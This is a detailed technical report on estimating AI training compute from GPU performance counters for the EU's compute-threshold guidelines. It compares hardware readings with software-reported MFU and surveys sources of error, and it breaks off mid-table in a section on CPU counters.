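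One of the annex's two hardware examples is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization (U) of 50%, the European Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission does not tie U to any counter, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen for U. If U were the nvidia-smi percentage and the chips were always busy, U would be 100% and the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁴. If U were 25%, the average MFU in NVIDIA's 608 training jobs, the total would be 3.3 × 10²³.

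U should be OFU, which is tensor activity corrected for clock speed, and H should be the peak for the number format in use. The nvidia-smi percentage is unsuitable for U because it doesn't measure arithmetic, and tensor activity alone leaves out the clock speed. Using the MFU that a developer's training software reports would make the hardware approach pointless. That MFU is the total from the model's formula divided by N × L × H, so multiplying it by N, L and H gives back the design-based estimate, including any errors in the formula.

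H can also be overstated. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit tensor work, twice the figure in the Commission's example. The higher figure applies only with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when a matrix has zeros in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not reach that rate, so a developer who used it for H would report double the real total.

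The European Commission accepts any method if the developer judges the estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The margin is there because precise estimates are difficult, for example while training is still under way. A developer who reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have reached the 10²⁵ threshold and still be within the margin. Developers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

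Some mistakes in the hardware formula fit inside 30% and others do not. For the 1,000 H100s in the worked example, the arithmetic gives:

| Mistake | Reported total (FLOP) | Correct total (FLOP) | Error as a share of the reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an nvidia-smi reading of 100% as U | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 65% |
| Using the datasheet peak with sparsity | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 50% |
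| Using the 16-bit peak for 8-bit work | 9.0 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Leaving out the clock speed | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 13% |
| Using 1,980 MHz as the maximum clock | 8.3 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²³ | 8% |

At least in this example, a wrong clock speed is tolerable under the guidelines, but a wrong format or utilization figure is not. Controlled tests have measured how far off OFU is when all the inputs are right.

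A correct hardware total can still differ from the legal total, because the guidelines count only some operations. Developers must count the compute that generated private synthetic training data, including samples they later discarded. They may leave out evaluations of the model, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers. Counters record all these operations in the same way, so an inspector would need job records to separate them.

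The guidelines also exclude recomputation, which job records can't separate out because it happens inside the training job. Training a model involves a forward pass that produces an output and a backward pass that works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and many developers save memory by discarding these results and calculating them again. Pedersen and colleagues estimate that a training step with full recomputation takes about four times as much computation as a forward pass, compared with three times normally. The counters would then show a total a third above the one that counts under the guidelines. This error is 25% of the reported figure, which leaves little of the Commission's margin for other errors.

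## What is the difference between counting exactly and sampling?

The formulas that convert tensor activity into FLOP assume that the reading covers the whole period of the work. Whether it does depends on how the software used the counter.

An exact count comes from a counter that ran for the entire period. A sample comes from a counter or sensor that ran for only part of it, and software assumes the rest was similar. A counter can give an exact total even if software rarely reads it. For example, a household electricity meter runs all the time, so a company that reads it once a month still learns how much power the household used, but not when.

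### How software collects an exact count

Wang and colleagues distinguish events, which circuits count directly, from metrics, which software calculates from events. For example, circuits count the pieces of data that requests look for in the shared cache and the pieces they find there. Software divides the second count by the first to get the cache's hit rate. An H100 has 2,785 events, from which software can calculate about 236,000 metrics.

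To count a kernel's events exactly, the software sets up the counters before the kernel starts, lets them run until the kernel ends, and then reads them. NVPerf builds a configuration that assigns one event to each physical counter. The count is exact only for the events in that configuration, so whoever controls the configuration decides what the chip counts.

Wang and colleagues' decoder is part of a profiler called UnitSight, which also lets users choose events directly. To check its values for individual SMs, they wrote a test kernel that kept different SMs busy for different lengths of time. Each block of threads recorded which SM it ran on and for how many clock cycles. UnitSight's counts of active cycles differed from these records by a median of 0.0% and at most 0.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small differences to the kernel reading its clock at slightly different moments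 from when the counter starts and stops. In a similar test, a kernel read data from only one slice of the shared cache, and UnitSight attributed at least 99.99% of the traffic to that slice.

An error of 0.2% is negligible next to the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines, but the test covered active cycles, which are a poor measure of arithmetic. The closest equivalent for tensor work comes from Pedersen and colleagues, who found they could predict Nsight Compute's operation counts to within 1,000 FLOP per kernel.

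### Why a chip cannot count everything at once

The shortage arises because each physical counter can follow only one event at a time and an SM has few counters. Wang and colleagues found that a running kernel can read eight of them through special registers. Four of these count events in the quarter of the SM where the warp is running, and the other four count events in the whole SM. Some of the 2,785 events belong to the caches and memory channels, but SM events still far outnumber SM counters. The reason is presumably cost, since customers buy the chip for its arithmetic and the manufacturer would have to build every extra SM counter 132 times on an H100.

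Profilers work around the shortage of counters by rerunning the kernel with different counters, or by rotating the counters among groups of events while the program runs. They can also read the few counters they have repeatedly over time, which shows how the work varied.

### Running the kernel again

Nsight Compute uses kernel replay by default. According to NVIDIA, the tool divides the requested metrics into passes, each small enough for the available counters. It first saves all the GPU memory the kernel can reach. Then it runs the kernel, counts the first set of events and identifies the memory the kernel changed. Before each later pass it restores that memory, so the kernel always starts from the same data. If one pass is enough, the tool skips the saving and restoring.

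Within a pass the count is exact, because the counters run for the whole kernel. NVIDIA describes the overhead of the hardware counters as very low. Most of the overhead comes from other things the tool does. By default it runs kernels one at a time, even if the program would have overlapped them. It also empties the caches between passes, prepares the chip before each pass and processes the data afterwards. The tool collects some metrics by inserting extra instructions into the kernel, which slows it down most, but NVIDIA says the slowdown does not affect the values of those metrics.

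Kernels that need an answer from the host computer while they run typically hang under kernel replay, because the host answers only during the first pass. For these kernels, Nsight Compute can rerun the whole application and collect one set of events per run, but the application has to launch the same kernels in the same way every time. Another mode replays a marked stretch of the program as one unit, which lets kernels overlap but gives only a total for the stretch.

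Replay causes errors when the passes differ. NVIDIA's example is a hit rate calculated from hits counted in one pass and requests counted in another. If the kernel is too short to reach a steady state, which generally takes more than 20 microseconds, the calculated rate can exceed 100%. NVIDIA's tool deliberately doesn't correct such values. FLOP counts are less at risk, since a matrix kernel should execute the same tensor instructions on every pass.

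Replay also distorts timing. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of database queries on GPUs, describes a tool that runs each query once without a profiler to get the true duration, once with the lighter profiler Nsight Systems, and twice with Nsight Compute under different settings. Nsight Compute considerably slowed the queries as a whole. Its times for individual kernels came close to those of Nsight Systems only when the researchers switched off its default clock control. An inspector could therefore take the operation count from Nsight Compute but should take the duration from a run without a profiler.

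Measuring the overhead properly takes at least two profiled runs, because attaching the tool and collecting many metrics each add overhead. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses counter readings to check the size of the language model a provider is running. Its published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) compares ordinary inference with two profiled runs, one that collects a single timing metric and one that collects everything the check needs, on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

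Wave needs data for only two generated tokens (words or parts of words), so the provider incurs the profiling overhead only briefly. Profiling a single training step would limit the overhead in the same way.

### Rotating the counters

DCGM can't replay work, because the job it monitors has to keep running. When an operator requests more metrics than the counters can collect at once, DCGM multiplexes them, sampling groups of events in turn and estimating each metric from the samples it collected.

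NVIDIA's example for the T4, a Turing-generation GPU, shows that SM activity, SM occupancy, tensor activity and 32-bit activity can all be measured together. Activity in the 64-bit and 16-bit pipelines needs the same counters, so adding either one starts the rotation. Memory activity uses other counters and never conflicts with these metrics. On the older V100, even SM activity and tensor activity cannot be measured together. A meter that needed only tensor activity would avoid rotation, unless the operator's own monitoring requested conflicting metrics.

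The danger of multiplexing is a program whose rhythm matches the rotation. Suppose each step of a training job lasts 300 milliseconds. The tensor cores work without a break for the first 100 and are idle for the other 200, while the chip moves data. The true tensor activity is 33%. Suppose also that the monitoring software rotates three groups of events every 100 milliseconds, with tensor activity in one of them. It sees 100 milliseconds out of every 300 and multiplies the count by three. The reading then depends on when the tensor group's turn starts:

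| Start of the tensor group's turn, after the burst begins | Tensor work during the turn | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| 50 ms | 50 ms | 50% |
| 100 ms | 0 ms | 0% |
| 200 ms | 0 ms | 0% |
| 250 ms | 50 ms | 50% |

As long as the step and the rotation both take exactly 300 milliseconds, the turn starts at the same point in every step, so the reading stays at 100% or 0% however long the job runs.

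If the step takes 310 milliseconds instead, each turn starts 10 milliseconds earlier in the step than the one before. After 31 rotations, or 9.3 seconds, the turns have started at 31 evenly spaced points in the step. The software has measured for 3,100 milliseconds and recorded 1,000 milliseconds of tensor work. That is 32.3%, which exactly matches the true activity, 100 ÷ 310.

Real training steps vary in length, so the starting point is closer to random. In the 300-millisecond example, the reading from a single rotation would then have a standard error of 33 percentage points. If the starting points are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of rotations, to about 6 points after ten seconds and 0.3 points after an hour.

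Near-matches are a bigger problem for short inspections. With a step of 300.1 milliseconds, the starting point takes 15 minutes to drift through the whole step. A one-minute check could therefore show 90% or 0%, although the total for a month would be about right. If the software chose the order of the groups at random, no program could stay synchronized with it.

Multiplexing also makes frequent readings unreliable. DCGM can report up to ten times a second, but NVIDIA warns that multiplexed metrics come back as zeroes at higher frequencies. Presumably some groups have not yet been measured when a reading is due. These false zeroes look the same as readings from an idle chip. If a chip's true tensor activity were 40% and half of its readings were false zeroes, the average would be 20%.

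When someone pauses DCGM, it returns blank values, which are safer because software can tell them apart from zeroes. A regulator would still need a rule for filling the gap, and the strictest rule would assume that the chips ran at peak speed the whole time. For the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example, each blank hour would then add 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.4% of the month's total. An honest operator could accept that for an occasional pause, but long or frequent pauses would add much more to its total.

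### Reading the counters at short intervals

Nsight Compute, CUPTI and UnitSight can also read the counters many times while a kernel runs, which NVIDIA calls performance-monitor (PM) sampling. The resulting timeline can show, for example, that the tensor cores were idle at the start of a kernel. The name is slightly misleading, because if the counters keep running between readings, the values should add up to the same total as a single reading at the end.

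PM sampling doesn't add counters, so Nsight Compute still needs several passes to collect a full timeline, and the results then have to be aligned. *Warpline* (2026), a system that helps AI agents speed up GPU kernels, uses 19 time series from PM sampling, including tensor-core activity. It records the kernel's instructions in a separate run, so it matches the two sets of data by the times when warps were active.

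Other programs on the same GPU also complicate sampling. In *Timeline View of Using PM Sampling to Get Tenso Core Utilitation*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user noticed a 256-microsecond gap between the raw output and the graphical display. According to the answer, the display hides samples taken while other programs were using the GPU, but the raw output includes them. The time the GPU takes to switch between programs also varies unpredictably. This matters little for measuring a chip's total compute, but a regulator measuring one model's compute would have to separate the programs.

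For tensor activity, PM sampling offers only the average and the maximum, and a compute total needs only the average. Used as a permanent meter, PM sampling would produce far more data than a total requires. It would be more useful for checking a slower meter, since it can show how long bursts of tensor work last and whether they might match the meter's rotation.

### Counters that run all the time

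On Hopper and later chips, NVML provides performance metrics through an interface called GPM, which NVIDIA released in October 2022. Software takes one sample at the start of a period and another at the end, and NVML calculates the metrics for the whole period. The counters run continuously instead of taking turns in groups, so a program cannot synchronize with the readings. The DCGM documentation now describes counter groups as a feature of older hardware, so the multiplexing problem mainly affects chips from before Hopper.

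Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference between GPM and any of DCGM, Nsight Systems or Nsight Compute. A programmer could therefore use a profiler without switching off the meter, which would remove the main innocent reason for gaps in the record.

The team read GPM once a minute for four weeks on a working cluster with 208 H100s. At that rate, each chip produces 43,200 readings in a 30-day month, which is easy to store. Both GPM and nvidia-smi report GPU utilization, but GPM uses counters and nvidia-smi uses samples. The counted version had a correlation of 0.86 with the chips' power draw, and the sampled version 0.79. Part of the difference may come from rounding, since nvidia-smi gives whole percentages. SM utilization from GPM had a higher correlation with power draw, at 0.95.

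GPM readings need careful interpretation because some are shares of clock cycles and others are shares of time. Wassermann and colleagues noticed this when SM utilization came out higher than GPU utilization, which at first seemed impossible. Suppose every SM is active for 30 seconds at 1,800 MHz, then idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. The active period contains 84% of the minute's cycles, so SM utilization is 84%, while GPU utilization, which is a share of time, is 50%.

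They found signs that GPM's tensor metric behaves in the same way. The inspector would still get the right total in FLOP by multiplying tensor activity by the average clock speed over the whole minute, but multiplying by the working speed of 1,800 MHz would overstate the total by 68%. The error would usually be smaller, because the clock of a busy training cluster would rarely fall this far. The choice of clock speed still matters, and the clock readings that software collects alongside GPM are only samples.

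Differences in definition can also make GPM look inaccurate. On scientific programs and benchmarks, its raw readings differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of about 28 percentage points for SM utilization and 9 for occupancy. Nsight Compute measures only while kernels run, but GPM also includes the time between them. After Wassermann and colleagues adjusted for this and for the clock speed, the gaps fell to about 2 points and 1 point.

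On Hopper and later chips, GPM is the best of these modes for continuous metering. It can't assign work to individual kernels and doesn't release its raw counts. Its samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, which is fine for a monthly total. On older chips, the closest substitute is DCGM, set to collect only tensor activity and metrics that can be collected at the same time.

A more serious gap is that GPM has no separate metric for 8-bit floating-point work, which runs at twice the 16-bit rate on an H100. It does separate integer, 16-bit and 64-bit tensor work, which would help a regulator whose threshold excludes integer operations. An inspector could estimate the 8-bit share by running Nsight Compute on a few training steps, counting the operations in each format and applying the proportions to the GPM readings for the whole run. That would work only if those steps were typical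 of the rest.

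## How close do counter-based totals come to the true figure?

In controlled tests, totals calculated from tensor activity and clock speed come within a few percent of the operations the chip executed. On real training jobs, they differ from the developer's software figure by about a quarter on average, though by less on most large jobs. Some of that gap comes from error in the software figure, and some from the two figures counting different things.

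The "true" figure could be the number of operations the hardware executed or the number the model's formula requires. *Performance metrics*, a documentation page for Google's MaxText training library, defines model FLOP as the operations a model needs regardless of implementation or hardware limits. Hardware FLOP also depend on how the software is written. They are normally higher because they include padding (zeros that fill out a matrix), recomputation, and steps repeated after a failure.

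Counters can only measure the operations the hardware performs. The European Commission's guidelines let developers leave out recomputation, so the total used for legal purposes is closer to the one calculated by formula.

### Recomputation and repeated work

Full recomputation adds about a third to the operations in a training step, but many developers recompute only some of the intermediate results. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes a selective method in which the hardware executes about 1 + s/6h times the model's operations, where s is the sequence length in tokens and h is the model's hidden size (how many numbers represent each token). With a sequence of 2,048 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, the extra work is about 4%. For the paper's trillion-parameter model, MFU was 56.3% and the equivalent hardware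 figure was 57.0%.

An inspector therefore has to know which method a developer used. Pedersen and colleagues describe a model for generating images and video, trained on 256 GB200 GPUs. The software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counters showed 34%. The software's formula had left out full recomputation, and including it raised the MFU to 33%, which the engineers thought explained the difference. Under the EU guidelines, however, 26% would be the better figure, and a total based on the counters would be 31% too high.

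Failures also add to the hardware number. A job that fails restarts from its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then, so the counters record those steps twice. If a job saves a copy every hour and fails once a day, it repeats about half an hour of work a day, or 2%.

Restarts also slow a job temporarily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining and 18% once the slow steps after restarts are included. A counter running throughout would record the slow steps correctly, but a developer who used the steady 21% for the entire run in the European Commission's hardware formula would overstate the total by about 17%.

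### Padding

A matrix kernel divides its output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a block of threads. If the output doesn't divide evenly, the kernel fills the empty parts of the last tiles with zeros, and the tensor cores do the arithmetic on those zeros too.

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* illustrates this with tiles of 128 by 128. An output of 256 by 256 takes exactly four tiles. Adding a single column makes it 256 by 257, which takes six tiles, and two of them are almost entirely empty. The result needs 0.39% more operations, but the chip executes 50% more. If the rows and columns being multiplied have a length of 1,024, the figures are:

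| Output | Tiles | FLOP required | FLOP executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 134.2 million | 134.2 million |
| 256 × 257 | 6 | 134.7 million | 201.3 million |

The empty tiles make up a smaller share of the work as matrices grow. An output of 4,097 by 4,097 is also one row and one column too large, but it causes only about 6% extra work.

Newer kernels round the matrix up to whole tiles and then round the number of thread blocks up to whole clusters, so even a matrix that fits its tiles exactly can involve some padding.

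Pedersen and colleagues measured how much padding adds to the operation count on H100 and GB200 chips by comparing Nsight Compute's count with the number the formula requires. For square matrices with sides of at least 4,096 that were multiples of 128, padding added 2–3% on average and at most about 9%. For other sizes above 4,096, it added about 5% on average and up to about 12%. For sizes below 512, it could add more than 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small. TF32, the shortened 32-bit format, had more padding than the other formats because NVIDIA's library used different kernels for it.

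The same NVIDIA guide describes another effect that slows kernels without making the total less accurate. An A100 has 108 SMs, so it can run a kernel with 108 large tiles in one round. A kernel with 117 tiles needs a second round in which only 9 SMs work, so it takes almost twice as long. The idle SMs perform no operations, but they also lower tensor activity, so the total stays correct.

Padding and recomputation together can require a large correction. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier worked example executed 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP in a month. If the job used full recomputation and had 3% padding, the model's formula would give about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

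### The controlled test

The best evidence on accuracy comes from 3,500 matrix multiplications that Pedersen and colleagues ran on the two chips, 500 for each combination of chip and number format. They chose the dimensions at random and repeated each multiplication for five minutes. The formula is exact for a single multiplication, so they could calculate the true MFU from the measured speed. They compared it with OFU, their estimate from tensor activity and clock speed. Then they used one pass of Nsight Compute to measure the padding in each multiplication and corrected OFU for it.

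| Chip | Format | Mean error of OFU (points) | Mean error after correction (points) | Share within 2 points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64%, 100% |
| H100 | TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44%, 99% |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73%, 100% |
| GB200 | 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86%, 100% |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65%, 100% |
| GB200 | 8-bit | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96%, 100% |
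| GB200 | 4-bit | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87%, 95% |

The errors are in percentage points of the chip's peak, so an error of 2 points is 4% of the total for a chip running at 50% of its peak and 8% for a chip at 25%.

Because the correction removes only the padding, the corrected errors also indicate how well OFU measured the operations the hardware executed. On the H100, the corrected error was less than 0.1 points for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Nearly all of the uncorrected error on that chip therefore came from padding, and a regulator who wanted to know only what the hardware executed would not need the correction.

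On the GB200, the correction helped much less. Corrected OFU was about 1 point too low, which Pedersen and colleagues think is probably because the counters were read 10,000 times a second. The uncorrected figures for this chip probably look good partly because this error offset the increase from padding. A meter that read the counters every 30 seconds might not have this error, in which case its uncorrected readings would be slightly too high.

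The errors were larger when the same team used OFU to compare number formats on a GB200. For large matrices, OFU overestimated the speedup over TF32 by 4% for 16-bit (1.85 times, against a measured 1.78), 7% for 8-bit (3.51 against 3.27) and 11% for 4-bit (6.75 against 6.10). A regulator would want to test this further, because developers have begun to train with 4-bit numbers.

Clock readings are a much smaller source of error. DCGM reports tensor activity as an average but clock speed at a single instant, so a single clock reading can be unrepresentative. Pedersen and colleagues recorded both values every second for 50 minutes on a GB200 doing 16-bit matrix work, then recalculated OFU from readings up to 30 seconds apart. With readings 30 seconds apart, the 95% margin of error was at most ±0.22 percentage points on an OFU of about 55%, or 0.4% of its value. Random errors of that size would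 almost entirely average out over a month. DCGM averages tensor activity over 30 seconds at most, so less frequent readings would give a less reliable average.

OFU omits arithmetic on the ordinary cores, and the test could not measure that work. The test's matrix multiplications ran on the tensor cores, and the usual formulas for MFU also count only matrix multiplication.

### Production jobs

The NVIDIA team's 608 training jobs are a harder test because real jobs move data, wait for other machines and use many matrix sizes. They came from 26 users in one internal research group, and all ran on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software. Pedersen and colleagues compared the MFU that Megatron-LM reported with OFU calculated from DCGM readings taken every 30 seconds.

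Average MFU (25.1%) and average OFU (25.0%) were almost the same. For individual jobs, however, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, a quarter of the average value, and about a fifth of the jobs differed by more than 10 points. The correlation across all jobs was a moderate 0.53.

Megatron-LM had used a wrong formula in 82 of the jobs, and excluding them raised the correlation to 0.78. But about 17% of the remaining jobs (nearly 90) still differed by more than 10 points.

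The size of the job made a large difference. These are eight of the thirteen sizes in the data:

| GPUs in job | Jobs | Mean MFU | Mean difference from OFU (points) | Difference as a share of MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
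| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

One of the wrong formulas explains the differences for the 288-GPU jobs. The differences for the 16-GPU jobs are more worrying because Pedersen and colleagues don't explain them. These were all close to 12 points, which suggests a consistent cause rather than random noise. Either the formula was wrong for those jobs too, or OFU was.

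For jobs of 768 GPUs or more, the mean difference was below 5 points at every size. Training runs near the legal thresholds use thousands of chips, so these results are the most relevant for a regulator. An error of 11% would fit well inside the European Commission's 30% margin. However, the results cover only 158 jobs, all from the same research group.

The training run on 6,144 GB200s adds some support. Pedersen and colleagues analysed 711 hours of it and found that the software and the counters agreed to within 1 point on average. The correlation between the two was 0.718 from moment to moment and 0.977 across the averages of the run's 174 jobs. The published graph shows both the software and counter figures relative to the mean MFU, so readers can't tell what percentage of the total 1 point represents.

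Correlation is a poor test of a meter's accuracy, because a meter that always read 30% too high would correlate perfectly with the true figure. That meter would be fine for finding inefficient jobs, which is what NVIDIA wanted, but it would wrongly show some developers to be over a legal threshold.

### When the software count is wrong

Enskat and Wiesner point out that the MFU that training software reports does not depend on any reading from the chip. A counter reading is therefore a useful check on it, and a large difference between the two is a reason to investigate.

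The 288-GPU job whose software reported 54% while the counters showed 26% was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This model compressed each token's data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before the experts processed it, so they had much less work to do. Megatron-LM's formula still used 2,048 for the experts, which made the reported total about three times too high.

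The correction lowered the software figure to 18.45%, but the counters had shown 25.58%, which is 39% higher. Full recomputation and about 4% padding would together produce that gap, but Pedersen and colleagues don't mention whether the job used recomputation. The counters exposed a serious error, but the two figures still differed by more than the EU margin.

The other formula error affected models that mix several types of layer. The software counted each layer as if it were ordinary attention followed by a dense network, and reported an MFU of 24.5% when the counters showed an OFU of 15.6%. After engineers corrected the formula, runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of about 18% and an OFU of about 18.6%. This is the most convincing case because the corrected formula agreed with the counters to within 4% on new runs.

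Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large differences consistently came from wrong formulas, not from OFU. However, they based this on the largest differences, and the differences for the 16-GPU jobs remain unexplained.

Other developers have found similar errors. In May, Chen Cui (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, proposed a code change called *THD-aware FLOPS via cu_seqlens* to fix the count for packed training data. Developers often pack several short texts into one long sequence to avoid wasting space. Attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, needs work that grows with the square of a text's length, but it doesn't cross from one text to the next. The old code squared the length of the whole sequence, so for a sequence of 4,096 tokens that holds eight texts of 512, its attention count was eight times too high.

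Cui compared the old and new code on identical runs. For one language model, the old count was 4.4% too high with sequences of 2,048 tokens and 117% too high with sequences of 4,096. For a model that also processes images, it was 194% too high. Training speed was the same in each pair of runs, and only the reported FLOP changed. The fix doesn't affect ordinary pretraining, where the code's formula already fitted the data. NVIDIA's documentation for this code, *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils*, now lists functions that read the true lengths of the texts.

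Correct formulas can still give different totals because they follow different conventions. A language model predicts each token from earlier ones, so attention needs only half of the possible token pairs. MaxText used to count all the pairs and now counts half. Attention is around 10% of total compute for sequences of 8,000 tokens but may be about 90% for 128,000, so counting all the pairs can almost double the total for a model trained on very long texts. A law that relied on formulas would have to specify which convention to use.

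Fine-tuning is another difficult case. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, which saves part of the backward pass. verl-omni's *Diffusion FLOPs / MFU*, documentation for an open-source training tool, warns that its formula ignores this saving and so overestimates the compute. It recommends using MFU only to compare runs on the same setup. A counter would measure a LoRA run without a special formula.

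### Checks from outside NVIDIA

NVIDIA employees produced all the OFU results, using the company's own tools to test its counters on jobs run by their colleagues. There is no sign that this biased the results, and they published unfavorable findings too. But NVIDIA sells the chips and benefits if customers trust the readings. The study also involved nobody with a reason to make a job look smaller than it was.

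No one else seems to have published a test of OFU. Wang and colleagues checked the counts of active cycles but did not test tensor activity against a known amount of matrix work. Wassermann and colleagues checked NVML's readings for whole SMs, using a chemistry simulation and standard scientific benchmarks rather than AI training. They found that one reading a minute is enough for jobs that last at least two hours and are inactive for no more than 20% of that time.

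Independent researchers also tend to use Nsight Compute as their reference. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small NVIDIA devices, used it on a desktop GPU to check counts calculated from formulas, because the small devices lacked some of the counters. If Nsight Compute miscounted operations, most published checks would share the error. A large error is unlikely, because its counts exactly match those calculated from the block sizes of NVIDIA's kernels.

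Nsight Compute's percentages are less reliable than its counts. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the tool holds a GB200's clock at 1,094 MHz, about half its maximum, which slowed the kernels in the study by a factor of about 1.8. With the clock released, the share of peak performance fell for all 35 kernel configurations, by 0.1% to 47.1%. The main reason is that memory does not speed up with the clock, so a faster chip spends more of its cycles waiting for data. An inspector should therefore avoid the tool's percentages as well as its timings.

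An outside laboratory could repeat most of the controlled test without access to any company's fleet, using an H100 or GB200, matrices of known sizes, a stopwatch and the public software that NVIDIA used. Only the 4-bit test depended on an internal program.

### Partitioned GPUs

The clearest faults in counter readings occur when an operator splits a GPU into partitions for several users. Large training runs normally use whole chips, so these faults matter more for small jobs and rented machines.

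When partitions are equal in size, their readings are consistent with the reading for the whole chip. In an NVIDIA example, an A100 has two partitions of 42 SMs, each active 98.6% of the time. A partitioned A100 offers 98 SMs in total, so the whole-chip reading should be 2 × 42 ÷ 98 × 98.6%, or 84.5%, which is the value DCGM shows. An inspector who used the unpartitioned chip's 108 SMs to convert tensor activity into FLOP would get a total 10% too high.

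Counters have given impossible readings on a GPU split into unequal partitions. In February 2024, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum ran the company's load generator on an A100 with two partitions and reported the result in *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*. SM activity was 0.977 on one partition and 1.294 on the other, although the maximum possible value is 1. The partitions had 42 and 56 SMs, and the higher reading is close to 56 ÷ 42 (1.33), as it would be if the software had divided by the wrong number of SMs.

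Another forum thread, *MIG Instances Utilization Calculation*, describes an H100 with four partitions of three different sizes. Graphics engine activity was at least 0.98 on every partition but only 0.422 for the whole chip. The largest partition had three of the chip's seven compute slices, and three sevenths of its reading is 0.422, so DCGM appears to have left the other partitions out of the total. The tensor readings from the same command do add up, since their average weighted by the number of SMs is 0.88 and DCGM showed 0.876 for the whole chip. A meter based on engine activity would have missed more than half of the use in this instance, an error that a meter based on tensor activity would have avoided.

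Power readings can't show which partition caused an odd value, because NVIDIA reports power only for the whole GPU (*On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, 2025).

NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* for version 3 list several other faults. Before version 3.1.3, all values on partitioned GPUs became incorrect after a few hours. On H100s, some readings were missing until later updates. The notes for version 3.1.3 also list a known issue in which readings on a V100 can drop to zero after a while when two or more programs use the chip. An inspector would need to know which version of DCGM produced a record to judge whether its zeroes are genuine.

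## How exact have CPU performance counters been?

Intel introduced performance counters to its central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers, with the Pentium in 1993, so researchers have had three decades to test them. Tests found that counts of completed instructions are accurate to within about 1%, and often much better. Counts of floating-point operations, which compute laws would need, were much less accurate, and on one generation of Intel chips they could be six times too high.

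### The same programs on nine machines

Weaver and McKee (2008), in *Can Hardware Performance Counters be Trusted?*, tested the count of retired instructions, which should be reliable. A CPU often starts instructions before determining whether the program needs them, and discards the results of those it doesn't need. An instruction retires when the CPU finishes it and makes the result final. A given program should therefore retire the same number of instructions on every machine that can run it, regardless of how many other instructions are started and discarded.

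Weaver and McKee ran two standard sets of test programs, SPEC CPU 2000 and 2006, on nine machines with Intel or AMD processors. They used identical program files on every machine and nearly always ran each program at least seven times. The counts for a single program varied by up to 1.07% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). After small changes to the set-up, the variation fell below 0.002% for every program.

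The largest error came from one instruction that programs use to convert fractions to whole numbers. The Pentium 4 counted it twice, while all the other processors counted it once. One graphics program executed it 6.9 billion times, which made the program's instruction count on the Pentium 4 2.44% too high. Weaver and McKee found the instruction by repeatedly halving the program's source code.

The operating system caused smaller errors. On every processor except the Pentium 4, the counter went up by one at each page fault, which occurs when a program touches a block of memory that the operating system has not yet prepared. Timer interrupts also added to the count.

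Some of the variation came from the programs themselves. A few programs use memory addresses as keys in lookup tables, so the number of instructions they execute depends on where the operating system puts their data. Linux randomizes these locations for security. These programs therefore did a different amount of work on each run, and the counter recorded it correctly.

### Which events repeat exactly

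Five years later, *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (Weaver, Terpstra and Moore, 2013) examined many more events and distinguished two kinds of error. Non-determinism means that identical runs give different counts. Overcount means that the hardware counts some instructions more than once, so the total is too high by the same amount on every run.

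They wrote a test program of about 227 million instructions by hand, so they could work out the correct count for each event by reading the code. They ran it ten times on each of eleven processor designs from Intel and AMD. Whenever a count was wrong, they removed parts of the program until they found the instructions responsible.

Very few events were both repeatable and correct. Retired conditional branches (points where a program chooses between two paths) met both criteria on several Intel generations, including Westmere and Sandy Bridge. Retired stores, which write data to memory, did so on Intel's Core 2. Nearly all other counts rose by one with each hardware interrupt, and the number of interrupts in a run is unpredictable. Weaver and colleagues think the cause is probably the instruction that returns control to the program after an interrupt. The processor splits it into several steps,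 and the last step probably finishes after the switch back to the program, so the program's count includes it. That instruction is neither a store nor a conditional branch, which would explain why those two counts were unaffected.

Floating-point events were harder to interpret. The table gives the counts for the same test program from events that record SSE instructions, which do arithmetic on several numbers at once:

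| Processor | Average count over ten runs | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Atom | 88,293,855 | 70,345 |
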